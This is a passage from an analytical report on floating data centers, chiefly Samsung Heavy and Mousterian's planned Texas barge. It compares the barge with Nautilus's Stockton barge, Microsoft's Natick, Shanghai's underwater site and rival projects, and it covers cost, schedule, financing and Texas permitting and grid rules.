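Nautilus's discharge permit describes an intake of about 6.5 million gallons a day and an expected temperature rise of no more than 4°F (2.2°C) in the returned water, according to the Central Valley Regional Water Quality Control Board's *Amended Notice of Applicability (NOA)* (2024). The State Lands Commission's staff put the intake at about 2% of the river's typical flow. At the same temperature rise, a 50 MW barge would have taken about 38% of that flow.

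The amount of water in the permit, warmed by 4°F, would carry away only about 2.6 MW of heat. A full barge would need to remove 6.5 MW, which would take about two and a half times as much water at the same temperature rise. DCD gives the pumps' normal flow as 4,500 gallons a minute, which matches the permit, and their maximum as 12,000, which would be enough. If Nautilus kept to the normal flow while tenants used all 5.58 MW they had leased by the time of the sale listing, the water would return more than 8°F warmer.

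That may never have happened, because tenants rarely use all the power they lease and several at Stockton only store backups there. A lightly loaded barge could therefore run for years without testing the cooling system or the river very hard. A barge full of AI chips would be much closer to its limit most of the time.

Nautilus's 2016 computer model predicted that the river would be at most 0.2°F warmer 500 feet from the outlet. But the model could not predict whether the barge would draw in its own warm discharge, according to the Central Valley Regional Water Quality Control Board's *Water Code 13383 Order, Nautilus Data Technologies* (2020). The board was also concerned about toxic algae, which had bloomed around the site between April and October and tend to grow faster in warm water. It ordered Nautilus to measure the temperature at the intake and outlet continuously, test the river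 for algal toxins twice a month in the warmer season, and plan what it would do if a bloom occurred or the discharge became too hot.

These measurements would be more useful to a regulator in Texas than the advertised PUE, especially if they came with a record of the servers' power use at the time. Without that record, a small temperature rise could mean either that the cooling works well or that few servers were running.

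California's rules for estuaries cap new discharges of warm water at 86°F (30°C) and at 4°F above the surrounding water, according to the 2020 order. The 2024 permit lists a looser limit of 20°F above the river, but the stricter statewide rule presumably still applies. A Texas river at 32°C (90°F) in August would exceed the 86°F cap before the barge added any heat. A barge at Stockton could not have operated legally in water that warm, but Texas sets its own limits, which may differ.

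Stockton also shows how much local wildlife can affect the design. To protect the delta smelt, a small endangered fish, Nautilus designed an intake with slots no wider than 1.75 millimeters and limited the speed of water approaching the screen to 0.18 feet (5.5 centimeters) a second. Federal biologists accepted this as sufficient. At that speed, a 50 MW barge warming its water by 2.2°C would need nearly 100 square meters of open screen, almost three times the area it would need under the common American guideline. Texas has protected species other than the delta smelt, which does not live there.

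The records support Nautilus on chemicals. The river already contained chlorodibromomethane, a by-product of chlorination, above the state's screening level, and the board accepted that nothing on the barge could add more of it. In 2024, after reviewing Nautilus's data, the board cut the required testing from four times a year to once a year. This supports Mousterian's promise of "zero process discharge" as far as chemicals go.

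Nautilus waited eighteen months for permission to discharge cooling water, from July 2017 to January 2019. The State Lands Commission also listed approvals from the US Army Corps of Engineers, two federal wildlife agencies and California's fish and wildlife department. If Mousterian applied for a similar permit in December 2026 and waited just as long, it would get the permit in June 2028, the last month of Samsung Heavy's target quarter. A second project of the same kind might go faster, but not necessarily if it is in another state and releases eight times as much heat.

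### Why there was no second barge

Tenants had leased 86% of the Nautilus barge's capacity by the time of the sale listing. DCD reported that an unnamed AI company had signed up for 2.5 MW and the data storage company Backblaze for 1 MW. If both still had their contracts when the listing appeared, they accounted for more than 60% of the leased power. San Joaquin County used the barge for backups and disaster recovery, and the city of Stockton was preparing to do the same.

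So tenants will trust a barge with their servers, at least for a few megawatts. A customer that loses a backup site still has its main one, and it can move 1 MW of equipment elsewhere fairly easily. A hyperscaler leasing 50 MW would have 16,000 or more AI chips on a single hull, and much more at risk if the power or cooling failed.

In November 2021, Jim Connaughton, then Nautilus's chief executive, hoped to see ten or more barges built within 24 to 36 months. In November 2024, the company put its only barge up for sale, according to Baxtel's *Nautilus Stockton*. DCD reported that its other barge projects had reverted to concepts that needed a partner to take them over.

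Nautilus proposed a data center barge in the port of Limerick, Ireland, in late 2018 and soon won approval, but new objections, the pandemic and the wait for electricity then delayed the project. In 2022 the company was still waiting for the Irish utility to say when it would get power. The Texas project also still lacks a grid connection.

The other problem was finding someone to pay. Pfleging did not want Nautilus to own and run dozens of data centers, so the plan was for a hyperscaler or a large data center company to finance each barge. Nautilus would build it, run it at first and later sell its share. In 2022 Pfleging said that one hyperscaler was interested, but Nautilus did not build a second barge. Pfleging also said that a planned site in Maine, on land but cooled with water in the same way, made sense only at 30 to 50 MW, and that few customers wanted that much. Samsung Heavy has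 chosen 50 MW, the top of that range. Demand for AI computing has grown greatly since 2022, so there are more possible tenants now, but a barge of that size still needs a very large one.

Nautilus now focuses on selling EcoCore, cooling equipment and data center modules based partly on what it developed for the barge. Most of its customers will be on land. The company evidently found the cooling system easier to sell without the barge. That may be the most discouraging part of Nautilus's experience in Stockton for Samsung Heavy, which needs customers to want the hull as well.

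Nautilus still appears to own the barge. Its website describes the data center as "still in successful operation", alongside company news from August 2026, and mentions no new owner. Nautilus originally wanted to keep a 15% stake after a sale and offered to continue managing the site. A buyer would need the State Lands Commission's consent to take over the river lease, which runs until September 2038. Rent began at $2,164 a year, so space on the water was one of the cheaper parts of the project.

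The barge has also not moved since it arrived. State staff wrote in 2018 that Nautilus could deploy it elsewhere in an emergency, but the sale listing calls it a "permanently affixed floating platform". Once a data center has a substation, fiber routes and tenants at one mooring, its owner has little reason to tow it away. Mobility is probably worth more to a lender than to a tenant, because the lender could recover the hull if the project failed.

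### Microsoft's servers on the seabed

Microsoft's Project Natick is the best-known experiment with servers in the sea. The company tested a single rack off California in 2015. In 2018 it put 864 servers in a steel cylinder about 12 meters long, filled it with dry nitrogen, sealed it and lowered it about 35 meters to the seabed off Orkney in Scotland, where it stayed for two years. The cylinder drew roughly 240 kilowatts, so a 50 MW barge would need about 200 times as much power.

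When servers failed, nobody repaired them. In 2020 Microsoft raised the cylinder and compared its failures with those in a control group on land. Six of the 855 submerged servers had failed (0.7%), as had eight of the 135 on land (5.9%). The often-repeated claim that servers are eight times as reliable under water comes from these figures. Chance does not easily explain a difference this large, but with only fourteen failures, the true ratio of failure rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 24.

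Microsoft's main explanations for the result were the nitrogen, which prevents the corrosion that oxygen and moisture cause, and the absence of people, who can bump into equipment or unplug the wrong cable. A crewed barge has neither advantage, because its staff breathe ordinary air, open doors and replace parts. The result is still a reason to keep damp air and unnecessary visitors out of Samsung Heavy's server halls.

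The experiment's disadvantages do not apply to a barge either. Md Jahidul Islam, a University of Florida professor who has studied threats to underwater data centers, warns that attackers could use sound against them because it travels well through water, and that failures in isolated capsules are hard to find (Rogelberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center*). On a barge, the servers stand in air and a technician can walk up to a broken one. Easy access matters much more for AI hardware than it did for Natick, because a single GB300 rack costs millions of dollars and no operator would leave it broken for two years.

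Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it was not continuing the project. PierNext reports that Microsoft had always intended it as a temporary experiment and still considered the lessons useful, so its end is weak evidence of technical failure. But Microsoft had the money, the servers and its own demand for computing, and it still chose to keep building on land after two years of good results.

### The underwater site off Shanghai

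HiCloud has developed the sealed capsule further, first putting data center modules in the sea off Hainan, in southern China, and then starting a larger project near Shanghai that uses electricity from offshore wind farms. The Shanghai project has a planned capacity of 24 MW in two phases, at a cost of about 1.6 billion yuan ($226 million), or roughly $9.4 million per megawatt. The first phase, which the developers finished building in October 2025, was planned as a 2.3 MW demonstration. Headlines usually give the 24 MW total, which is not evidence that anyone has run 24 MW of computers under water.

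The efficiency figures are also targets. The developers aimed for a PUE of no more than 1.15, the same as Nautilus advertises. PierNext reports an expected energy saving of 30 to 40% and attributes it to wind power, but wind power changes only the source of the electricity, so the saving would have to come from the cooling. At a PUE of 1.15, a saving of that size implies a comparison with data centers whose PUE is about 1.64 to 1.92, which is worse than the recent world average.

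The Shanghai project is useful to Samsung Heavy mainly as evidence of demand. It suggests that a developer can raise a couple of hundred million dollars for an unusual data center when a city is short of land and the government is supportive. The engineering is less relevant because HiCloud has to keep seawater out of pressure-tight capsules and bring them up for major repairs, while a barge operator has to deal with floods, passing ships and humid air.

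### The planned rivals

Among Samsung's rivals, Mitsui OSK Lines, a Japanese shipping company, and Kinetics, the Karpowership unit, have set the earliest date for a large floating data center. The partners want to convert an existing ship into a data center of 23 to 73 MW and have it in service in 2027, according to PierNext. One of Karpowership's floating power plants could moor alongside and supply the electricity. PierNext calls this supply renewable, although Karpowership's fleet mostly burns gas and oil.

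Mitsui OSK's plan with Kinetics avoids two of Samsung Heavy's difficulties, since the hull already exists and the power plant can come with it. The plan rests on an MOU signed in July 2025, and the wide range of capacities suggests that the partners had not settled the design. The conversion could also be difficult, as Nautilus found with its old barge, though a large cargo ship offers more room. Mitsui OSK is also pursuing conversions with Hitachi, so it does not depend entirely on Kinetics.

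| Project | Capacity | Hull | Power | Stage and target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Heavy and Mousterian | Possibly two units of 50 MW | New barge | Local grid | Engineering contract; second quarter of 2028 |
| Mitsui OSK and Kinetics | 23 to 73 MW | Converted ship | Power ship alongside | MOU; 2027 |
| Panthalassa | Many small units | New steel floats | Waves | Prototypes; commercial use in 2027 |
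| Atomarine | 75 to 100 MW a barge | New barge | Gas at first, nuclear later | Start-up's concept |
| Kraaken | 100 MW | Ship | Generated on board | Concept |

Panthalassa, an American start-up, raised $140 million in May 2026 in a round led by the investor Peter Thiel. Each of its floats has a sphere at the surface and a steel structure reaching nearly 280 feet (85 meters) down. As the float bobs, seawater moves through it and spins a turbine, which powers sealed AI servers inside. The company planned to deploy its third prototype, Ocean-3, in the northern Pacific during 2026. The launch, planned for off the coast of Washington state, had not yet happened when The Jerusalem Post published *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*.

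A fleet of Panthalassa's floats would not compete with Samsung Heavy for the same tenants. Computers scattered across the ocean can answer separate requests, but they cannot easily work together on one task as the chips in a single hall can. Technicians also cannot walk in to repair them. Panthalassa could well be the first company to run AI servers commercially on the open ocean, but that would not make it the first to run anything like a 50 MW data center there.

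Other shipbuilders are less advanced. Hanwha Ocean has a 60 MW concept, slightly larger than Samsung Heavy's, and HD Hyundai was also still exploring the market in November 2026. Both have similar yards and experience to Samsung Heavy, so either could catch up fairly quickly if a customer appeared. Keppel, a Singaporean company, has been interested for longer. Sverdlik reported in 2020 that it had invested $10 million in Nautilus to see whether the technology would suit Singapore, where land is scarce. The investment has apparently not yet led to a floating data center there.

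Announcements became more frequent in the second half of 2026. *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) groups Samsung Heavy and Mousterian with Seatrium, the wave power company Mocean Energy and the start-up Atomarine. Their designs range from 30 MW barges to 200 MW concepts. In *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure*, Atomarine promises 1.5 gigawatts of new capacity a year, which would require at least fifteen of its barges annually. The company's PUE figure of about 1.1 comes from a model.

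*Floating data center would provide water and electricity to 32,000 homes* (Uko, 2026) describes the Kraaken, a proposed 100 MW ship that would combine a power plant, a desalination plant and a data center. At typical American rates of use, 32,000 homes would need nearly 40 MW on average, so the computers might get little more than half of the ship's output. In October, Ocean Power Technologies and Stratum Holdings agreed in a non-binding letter of intent to explore offshore data centers running on wave, wind and solar power, according to Offshore Engineer's *OPT, Stratum Join Forces on Renewable-Powered Offshore Data Centers* (2026).

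Much like Samsung Heavy, a Japanese group led by the shipping company NYK would start with a floating data center beside an existing quay, where staff can reach it easily and power and fiber are close by. The group sees this as a step toward offshore sites, where access, communications and independent power remain hard problems, according to MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026). One member, the bank MUFG, is to look at financing, a problem Nautilus never solved for its later barges.

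### Could Samsung Heavy be first?

Nautilus has operated a floating data center commercially since 2021, so Samsung Heavy's will not be the first. According to Slashdot's summary of a Bloomberg report, the Texas project could become the first large-scale one. This is possible because the Stockton facility has a capacity of 6.5 MW, the Shanghai capsules are under water, and none of the bigger floating projects has entered service.

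Which project finishes first depends mostly on who signs a tenant first. If Mitsui OSK and Kinetics found one soon, they could convert a ship and bring in a power plant before Samsung Heavy delivered a new barge. Even their smallest version, at 23 MW, would have more than three times the capacity of the Stockton data center, and most people would call that large. Samsung Heavy's project is more developed, with an engineering contract, a nearly complete basic design and a classification society reviewing its 50 MW barge. Samsung Heavy is more likely to deliver the first large data center on a purpose-built hull than the first large floating data center of any kind.

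A tenant may gain little from being first. Google applied for a patent on a floating data center in 2008 and built four barges between 2010 and 2012, but never made clear what they were for. One ended up on the river near Stockton, and its remains were still visible in 2022, according to DCD. When Jamil Niazi, the city's chief information officer, first heard about the Nautilus barge, he thought it was the one Google left behind.

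## The company's claims about speed and cost

Kim Kyung-hee claimed in the November interview that Slashdot excerpted that Samsung Heavy can deliver a floating data center in as little as 12 months, about a year sooner than a developer could finish a comparable one on land in the United States. Kim acknowledged that floating data centers generally cost more to build, but expected cheaper Korean labor and a shorter schedule to make the overall cost roughly the same as for an American land site. Voltgrid News noted that both figures come from the company and nobody has independently checked them.

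Twelve months is believable for the yard work alone, if the main equipment is already on order. Because more steps follow the yard work, Samsung Heavy would need a construction contract by about the end of January 2027 to meet its 2028 target. The cost claim is harder to test because the company has published no price, but it is plausible if import duties are excluded.

### Building the barge and the site at the same time

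On land, builders usually put up most of the shell before installing the heavy equipment. A shipyard builds a hull from large steel blocks, fits pipes, cable trays and machinery into each block while it is still open, and then joins the blocks in a dock. Samsung Heavy Industries describes this as doing design, manufacturing and equipment integration at the same time. While the yard works on the hull, crews in Texas can drive the mooring piles, build the substation and lay the fiber. Min Suh stressed this overlap in the August release that Pipeline carried.

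The time it takes to get a barge working is then roughly:

time to service = max(yard work + voyage, site work) + connection and testing

Here "max" means whichever takes longer. If the yard work and voyage take 14 months and site preparation takes 12, the barge can be connected after 14. If the grid connection takes 30 months, the barge waits 16 months for power, and building it quickly doesn't bring it into operation any sooner. Area Development, citing the property firm CBRE, reports that utility connections commonly take two to four years in the main US markets.

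A developer on land can also overlap some of the work, by building the substation while the walls go up and ordering factory-made power and cooling modules. Kim's comparison implies about two years for a land site, but Crusoe broke ground in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, and OpenAI was using the first part of the campus by September 2025, about fifteen months later. Those buildings have more than twice the barge's capacity. Few developers could match that speed, because Crusoe had a very large customer and plenty of money. The barge may well be finished a year sooner than an average land project, but not sooner than the fastest ones in Texas.

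### Counting back from June 2028

Kim did not define when the 12 months begin or end. He spoke of "supply", so they probably end when the barge is ready to leave the yard. The barge then has to travel roughly 10,000 nautical miles to Texas through the Panama Canal, which takes about five weeks on a heavy-lift ship at 12 knots or ten weeks under tow at 6 knots. Two months is therefore tight for the voyage, mooring and shore connections.

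The tenant also needs time to install and test some 320 racks of servers, and three months would be quick for that work. The underwater site off Shanghai entered full operation in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, seven months after developers finished building its first phase.

| Milestone | With 12 months in the yard | With 18 months in the yard |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | June 30, 2028 | June 30, 2028 |
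| Barge moored and connected | March 31, 2028 | March 31, 2028 |
| Barge leaves South Korea | January 31, 2028 | January 31, 2028 |
| Construction contract signed | January 31, 2027 | July 31, 2026 |
| Tenant's lease signed | December 31, 2026 | June 30, 2026 |

The last row allows only a month between the lease and the construction contract, so the lenders would have to do most of their work beforehand. No tenant had signed by the start of December, so even the faster schedule left only about four weeks to sign one. A contract at the end of June 2027 would lead to commercial service around the end of November 2028, if everything else went to plan.

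Equipment is the biggest obstacle to a 12-month build. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* lists American waiting times of 68 to 113 weeks for pad-mounted transformers, 60 to 100 for generators and 38 to 63 for medium-voltage switchgear. If Samsung Heavy faced the same waits and ordered everything on the day it signed the contract, the transformers would arrive 16 to 61 weeks after the barge was due. Korean manufacturers might serve a Korean yard faster, although they also have many American customers. Samsung Heavy could reserve equipment before it has a contract, but it would be risking its own deposits on a project without a tenant.

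No completed project is directly comparable. Samsung Heavy signed the contract for Coral Sul, a floating gas plant now off Mozambique, in June 2017, and the vessel left the yard more than four years later, in November 2021. However, Coral Sul is far larger and more complicated than a data center barge. Mitsui OSK Lines and Kinetics allowed at least about a year and a half just to convert an existing ship, which is about 120 meters long according to Data Center Frontier's *Kinetics and Mitsui O.S.K. Lines Launch Innovative Floating Data Center Platform*.

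Samsung Heavy could save a few weeks by installing the servers in South Korea, but the tenant would then have to send perhaps $1 billion of computers across the Pacific on one barge. The tenant might prefer to wait and have them installed after the barge arrives.

### Mousterian's 1.5 gigawatts

In April 2026, Suh wrote on LinkedIn that Mousterian's partnerships would let it deliver "over 1,500 MW of capacity over the next 3 years", according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas-Headquartered Mousterian Emerges From Stealth to Create ‘Floating Data Centers’*. Suh said that placing barges beside existing power plants would cut development times "from years to quarters" by avoiding grid queues of more than five years.

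Reaching 1,500 MW by about April 2029 would take 30 barges of the current design. If the first entered service in June 2028, the other 29 would have to follow at nearly three a month over the next ten months. Eight barges of the 200 MW version would also be enough, but that design has only an approval in principle. At $12 million a megawatt, 1,500 MW would cost $18 billion excluding servers, more than twice Samsung Heavy's 2025 revenue.

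TechRadar's *Samsung showcases massive floating data center ship model* doubted the pace because the timelines for shipbuilding, permits and tenants are all unproven. Mousterian also develops sites on land beside water, so barges might not have to supply the total alone. Still, it had no construction contract for any barge eight months into the three years. Dallas Innovates reported that by August Suh was looking forward to "the first of many 100s of IT megawatts", a more realistic ambition.

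### What a land site costs

A fair comparison needs a price for a 50 MW data center on land, but published figures differ widely, partly because they cover different things. The table compares the range that CRE Daily reported from Cushman & Wakefield with averages from two other property firms, JLL (*2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook*) and CBRE (*Midyear Outlook*, 2026).

| Estimate | What it covers | Cost per MW | Cost of 50 MW |
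|---|---|---|---|
| Cushman & Wakefield | Complete new sites in the US and Canada, without AI chips | $8.9–23.3 million | $445 million–$1.17 billion |
| JLL | Global average for 2026, shell and core only | $11.3 million | $565 million |
| CBRE | The most demanding projects | $14–16 million | $700–800 million |

A separate JLL benchmark for single-tenant 50 MW buildings adds 10% for liquid cooling. Adding that to the global average gives about $12.4 million a megawatt. AI buildings often cost more, but Texas is one of the cheapest places to build in the Cushman & Wakefield guide. So $12 million a megawatt, or $600 million for 50 MW, is a reasonable price for the barge to match.

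### Whether Korean labor can close the gap

Land accounts for 7% of the cost of a new American data center, and the building and groundwork for 17%, according to Cushman & Wakefield. On a $600 million project, these come to $144 million. A barge replaces these costs with those of a hull, a server hall, moorings and an ocean voyage. Most of the rest of the budget pays for power and cooling equipment, its installation and a reserve for overruns, and a barge needs these too.

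Building in South Korea does little to reduce the price of that equipment. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) puts construction costs 26% higher in the most expensive European market than in the cheapest. For equipment, the difference is only 8%, because the same manufacturers sell it everywhere. Cheap labor can therefore lower the cost of steelwork and installation but has little effect on the price of transformers.

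If installation labor makes up a quarter of the $600 million and a Korean yard does that work for 40% less, the saving is $60 million. The barge would then match the land site's cost if its hull, server hall, moorings and voyage cost no more than about $204 million. Samsung Heavy's September order for two gas carriers came to $113 million a ship, including engines and refrigerated tanks. A barge hull without either should cost much less, so the budget looks achievable. But first designs rarely come in under budget, and a labor saving of 20% instead of 40% would reduce the budget to $174 million.

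A typical data center in South Korea costs $10.6 million a megawatt to build, compared with $6.5 million in Taiwan, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures in TechNode Global. Building one in a shipyard may cost less than building at an ordinary Korean site because shipyard workers repeat similar tasks with cranes and workshops close by.

The yards also rely on workers with little job security. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that subcontracted and dispatched workers make up about 63% of employment in South Korean shipbuilding, compared with roughly 16% in the whole economy. It also described serious injuries among migrant workers. A hyperscaler with labor standards for its suppliers might insist on better conditions, which could reduce the saving.

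A barge that opened a year sooner would start earning rent a year sooner, although it would also start to age sooner. KPMG's figures for operating costs and their share of revenue imply rents of around $2 million per megawatt per year at European cloud sites, or about $100 million a year for a 50 MW barge. The advantage of finishing early disappears if the barge has to wait for a grid connection.

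Published research gives little support for cost parity in Texas. Picano and Niyato's *Surveying the Evolution from Offshore Data Centers to Autonomous Oceanic Computing* describes a study that compared onshore, nearshore and offshore data centers. The study found that offshore sites can become attractive where land is scarce, as in Singapore, especially if developers plan them together with offshore renewable energy. Texas has plenty of cheap land, and the planned barges would run on grid power. Converge Digest's *Samsung Heavy Industries Envisions Floating Data Centers* (2026) predicts that such facilities will remain a useful niche because moorings, corrosion protection and specialized maintenance add to their cost.

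### Tariffs, insurance and maintenance

An import tariff could cancel the savings from Korean labor. The United States charges no ordinary duty on barges and most other commercial vessels, but it has repeatedly changed its additional tariffs on Korean goods and on steel products since 2025. The tariff may depend largely on whether customs officials treat the facility as a vessel or as data center equipment on a hull. A 15% tariff on a $500 million barge would cost $75 million, more than the labor saving in the example above. A developer building on land would also pay tariffs on any imported transformers and cooling equipment, so the difference in tariffs would be somewhat smaller. Kim does not mention tariffs in the published remarks.

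Insurers would have to cover the tenant's equipment as well as the $600 million facility. JLL estimates that this equipment can cost as much as $25 million a megawatt, or $1.25 billion for 50 MW, which would bring the total to about $1.85 billion. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026) gives a similar capital cost for an AI site in New York State, $3.8 billion for 100 MW of IT power, or $1.9 billion per 50 MW. On $1.85 billion of insured property, each additional tenth of a percentage point in the annual premium rate would cost $1.85 million a year.

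KPMG warns that data centers on land can already face higher premiums or exclusions from coverage because they concentrate so much expensive equipment. The owner of a barge would probably need separate policies for construction, the voyage and operation on the river. After a flood, the hull's insurer and the servers' insurer might disagree about which should pay. Converge Digest expects lenders and insurers to need new ways of assessing these risks.

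Maintenance should matter less. Maintaining the electrical and cooling equipment at a 30 MW land site costs roughly $1.5 million to $2 million a year, according to KPMG, and depends more on the number of machines than on the site's power capacity. A barge also needs hull inspections, painting, mooring upkeep and perhaps dredging. Even if these doubled the bill, the extra cost would be small compared with $100 million in rent. A trip to dry dock would be much more expensive because the servers would have to be shut down, so the owner would want the classification society to accept underwater inspections instead.

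### Chartering a data center like a tanker

Under the business model Tom's Hardware described in June, a shipowner would buy the barge and lease its capacity to an operator on a long contract, much as shipowners charter out tankers. The shipowner would borrow most of the price and repay the lenders from the operator's payments, which would be funded by the tenant's rent. The operator would not have to raise the full cost of the barge, and Samsung Heavy would sell to a customer used to buying expensive vessels. Capital would handle investment under its June MOU, but no one has announced an owner for the Texas barges.

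A loan of $600 million over 15 years at 8% interest would cost about $70 million a year. Rent of $100 million a year would leave about $30 million for running the barge, paying for the site and making a profit. If the tenant left after five years, the shipowner would still owe about $470 million.

The lease determines who bears that loss. The hyperscaler bears it if it has promised to pay for all 15 years whether or not it uses the barge. If the lease is shorter, the operator has to find another tenant. A young company such as Mousterian could not keep paying for an empty barge for long, so the loss would soon fall on the shipowner and its lenders. They would want a lease nearly as long as the loan, but a tenant unsure what AI hardware will look like in ten years may want a shorter one.

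The shipowner could also tow the barge to a place with more demand, but the new site would need deep enough water, permits, fiber and nearly 60 MW of power. A barge designed for the American 60-hertz grid would also need different or additional equipment in the many countries that use 50 hertz. Reselling the barge could be harder than reselling a tanker, because there are thousands of similar tankers but no established market for used data center barges. Nautilus put its barge up for sale in 2024 and still appears to own it. Barges would be easier to resell if Samsung Heavy built a series of identical ones, but the first owner could not count on that.

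Samsung Heavy's drillships show that mobile vessels can still lose much of their value. After oil prices fell in 2014, customers backed out of several drillship orders, leaving the company with five of the ships. In 2022 it agreed to sell four for about 1 trillion won in total, less than half of what the original buyers had agreed to pay.

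## Permission, grid access and opposition in Texas

Samsung Heavy can design the barge without knowing exactly where it will go, but Mousterian cannot apply for most permits until it has chosen a site. In Texas, a floating data center probably needs more permits than one on land. The state's rules for very large electricity users would also apply to two barges at one site, though most of them would not apply to a single barge.

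### The river and the Houston site

In August, The Next Web's *Samsung wants to float AI data centres in Texas* and TechRadar's *Samsung wants to bring a floating data center to Texas* reported that the first barge was expected to sit beside the gas plant in Houston, but in December the site was still an unnamed river in Texas.

These are probably the same commercial project. Both involve Mousterian and more than one barge, and Voltgrid News traces the river project to the engineering contract that prompted the August stories. It is still unclear whether they are at the same site.

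The choice of river affects permitting as well as engineering. Texas sets different temperature limits for fresh and tidal water, and a power plant with its own water intake could save Mousterian some of the permitting.

### Permits for the mooring and the water

Section 10 of the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899 requires permission from the US Army Corps of Engineers to build a structure in navigable water. The Corps's regulations count a "permanently moored floating vessel" as a structure, so the barge would need a permit, as would its piles and power cables. Dredging would also need the Corps's approval, and any change to a federal ship channel would need a separate review. The regulations set a target of 60 days for a decision on a complete application, but the Corps can take longer when other laws require more study, such as a review of effects on endangered species.

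The Clean Water Act counts heat as a pollutant, so Mousterian would need a permit to return warm water to the river even if it added nothing else. The exemptions for ships' routine discharges do not cover a vessel used as an industrial facility instead of for transport. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issues discharge permits in Texas.

Texas standards allow a freshwater stream to warm by up to 5°F (2.8°C) outside a mixing zone around the outlet. In tidal rivers the limit is 4°F for most of the year and 1.5°F (0.8°C) from June to August. Two barges would warm the whole lower Brazos by about 1.2°C at its dry-summer flow. That is within the freshwater limit but over the summer tidal limit, unless the tide brought in enough water to dilute the heat. The lower Brazos also has a maximum temperature of 95°F (35°C), which is higher than California's 86°F cap. An applicant can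 ask for looser limits by showing that fish and other wildlife would still be protected.

The federal rules on new cooling-water intakes may be harder to meet. They apply to facilities that can take in more than 2 million gallons a day, and they become much stricter above 10 million. One barge would take in about 124 million gallons a day if it warmed the water by 2.2°C, or about 27 million if it warmed the water by 10°C. At either volume, the barge would have to take in no more water than a closed-cycle system, such as a cooling tower that reuses its water, or prove that fine screens or other measures protect fish about as well. The Nautilus barge's permit describes an intake of only 6.5 million gallons a day, so its approval is a weak precedent.

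On a freshwater river, the intake also may not exceed 5% of the average annual flow, which is roughly 10 cubic meters a second for the Brazos. Two barges warming their water by 2.2°C would need 10.9 cubic meters a second, so they would have to warm it slightly more or draw from a larger river.

Mousterian might avoid the intake rules by mounting coolers outside the hull or by drawing water from a neighboring power plant's intake, which may not count as new if nobody enlarges it. When Mousterian launched in April, it planned to moor barges beside water-cooled thermal plants, according to Dallas Innovates. Sharing those plants' intakes could be an advantage of that plan, but many modern gas plants use cooling towers and have only small intakes.

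Texas also owns the water in its rivers. Anyone who diverts it for industry generally needs a water right, even if nearly all of it returns to the river. Mousterian could apply to the TCEQ for a new right, buy water from a river authority, or use part of the power plant's existing right. A new right on a river with many older claims might be unreliable in a drought, when holders of older rights take their water first.

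### Whether the barge is legally a vessel

Federal law defines a vessel as a craft that people use, or could use, for transport on water. In 2013, in *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach*, the US Supreme Court ruled that a floating home was not a vessel, because a reasonable observer would not think it was designed to carry people or things over water to any practical degree. The Coast Guard similarly regards some permanently moored craft as land structures and leaves their building and fire safety to local authorities.

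Regulators could treat a data center barge as either a vessel or a building. It would spend nearly all its life at one mooring, and its operator would use it as a building. But it would also have a ship-like hull and a class certificate, and its promoters advertise that tugs can move it. Mousterian would need the Coast Guard's view before Samsung Heavy finished the detailed design, because local fire codes and ship rules can require different exits, alarms and fire suppression. The Coast Guard could require warning lights and advise the Corps on the danger to passing ships even if it did not inspect the barge.

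The Jones Act of 1920 reserves the transport of goods between American ports for ships built in the United States and owned by Americans. It should not stop a Korean-built barge from operating in Texas, since a data center at a fixed mooring carries no goods between ports. US customs has taken this view of other foreign-built vessels that stay in one place, such as floating hotels. The delivery voyage from South Korea is not domestic transport either.

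Moving the barge later could be more complicated. If its owner towed it from Houston to another American port with a tenant's servers on board, customs might treat the servers as cargo rather than as the barge's equipment. A related law also reserves towing between American ports for American tugs. These restrictions make the barge slightly less mobile than its promoters suggest, but they do not affect the first project.

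### Would floating save time on permits?

The table compares a Texas barge with a typical land site that uses closed-loop cooling.

| Permission | Who decides | Land site | Moored barge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure in navigable water | Army Corps | Usually not needed | Needed |
| Discharge of heated river water | TCEQ | Usually not needed | Needed |
| Water intake and water right | TCEQ | Usually not needed on a public supply | Needed, unless the design avoids an intake or uses existing rights |
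| Status as a vessel | Coast Guard | Does not arise | Needs a decision |
| Air permit for backup generators | TCEQ | Needed | Needed |
| Stormwater permit for construction | TCEQ | Needed | Needed for substantial work on the bank |
| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator | Needed | Needed if the barge uses the grid |

A floating site can save time where local planning is slow, as the Hana Securities analyst expected for some coastal areas. It would save little time in Houston, because the city has no zoning ordinance and Texas counties have almost no power to impose one. A developer building on land there still needs building permits and state air and stormwater permits but, unlike the developer of a floating site, does not have to study fish, currents and ship traffic.

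Nautilus waited eighteen months for its discharge permit in California. In Texas, an individual permit normally takes about a year, and a neighbor with a legal interest can ask for a contested hearing, which resembles a trial and can add many months. To have the barge moored by the end of March 2028, Mousterian would need to apply in early 2027 and avoid a long dispute. The claim that a floating data center avoids lengthy permitting is therefore wrong for this project, unless an existing power plant's permits can cover much of the work.

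### What Senate Bill 6 means for two barges

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state, and the Public Utility Commission (PUC) regulates it. In 2025 the Texas Legislature passed *S.B. No. 6* to make very large new customers pay more of their own connection costs and to help ERCOT keep the power supply reliable. The law's main connection standards apply where "the total load at a single site" exceeds 75 MW, but the PUC may choose a lower threshold. The PUC's March 2026 draft rule kept it at 75 MW, according to Boldt's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*.

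One barge would draw 57.5 MW and stay below the threshold, but two at the same site would draw about 115 MW and cross it. If Mousterian added the second barge later, the standards would apply then, because the law also covers an expanded connection that takes a site over the threshold. Barges at separate sites might each remain below it.

A customer above the threshold must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the site, and make a financial commitment toward the power lines it needs. It must also disclose any similar request it is pursuing elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to withdraw this one. That rule targets developers who apply in several places and build in only one. Mousterian could therefore have to tell the utility that it is still choosing between two rivers.

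The PUC adopted the final connection standards in September. It dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to meet deadlines for taking power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). That makes a delay less damaging, which helps a project whose barge and grid connection have to be ready together.

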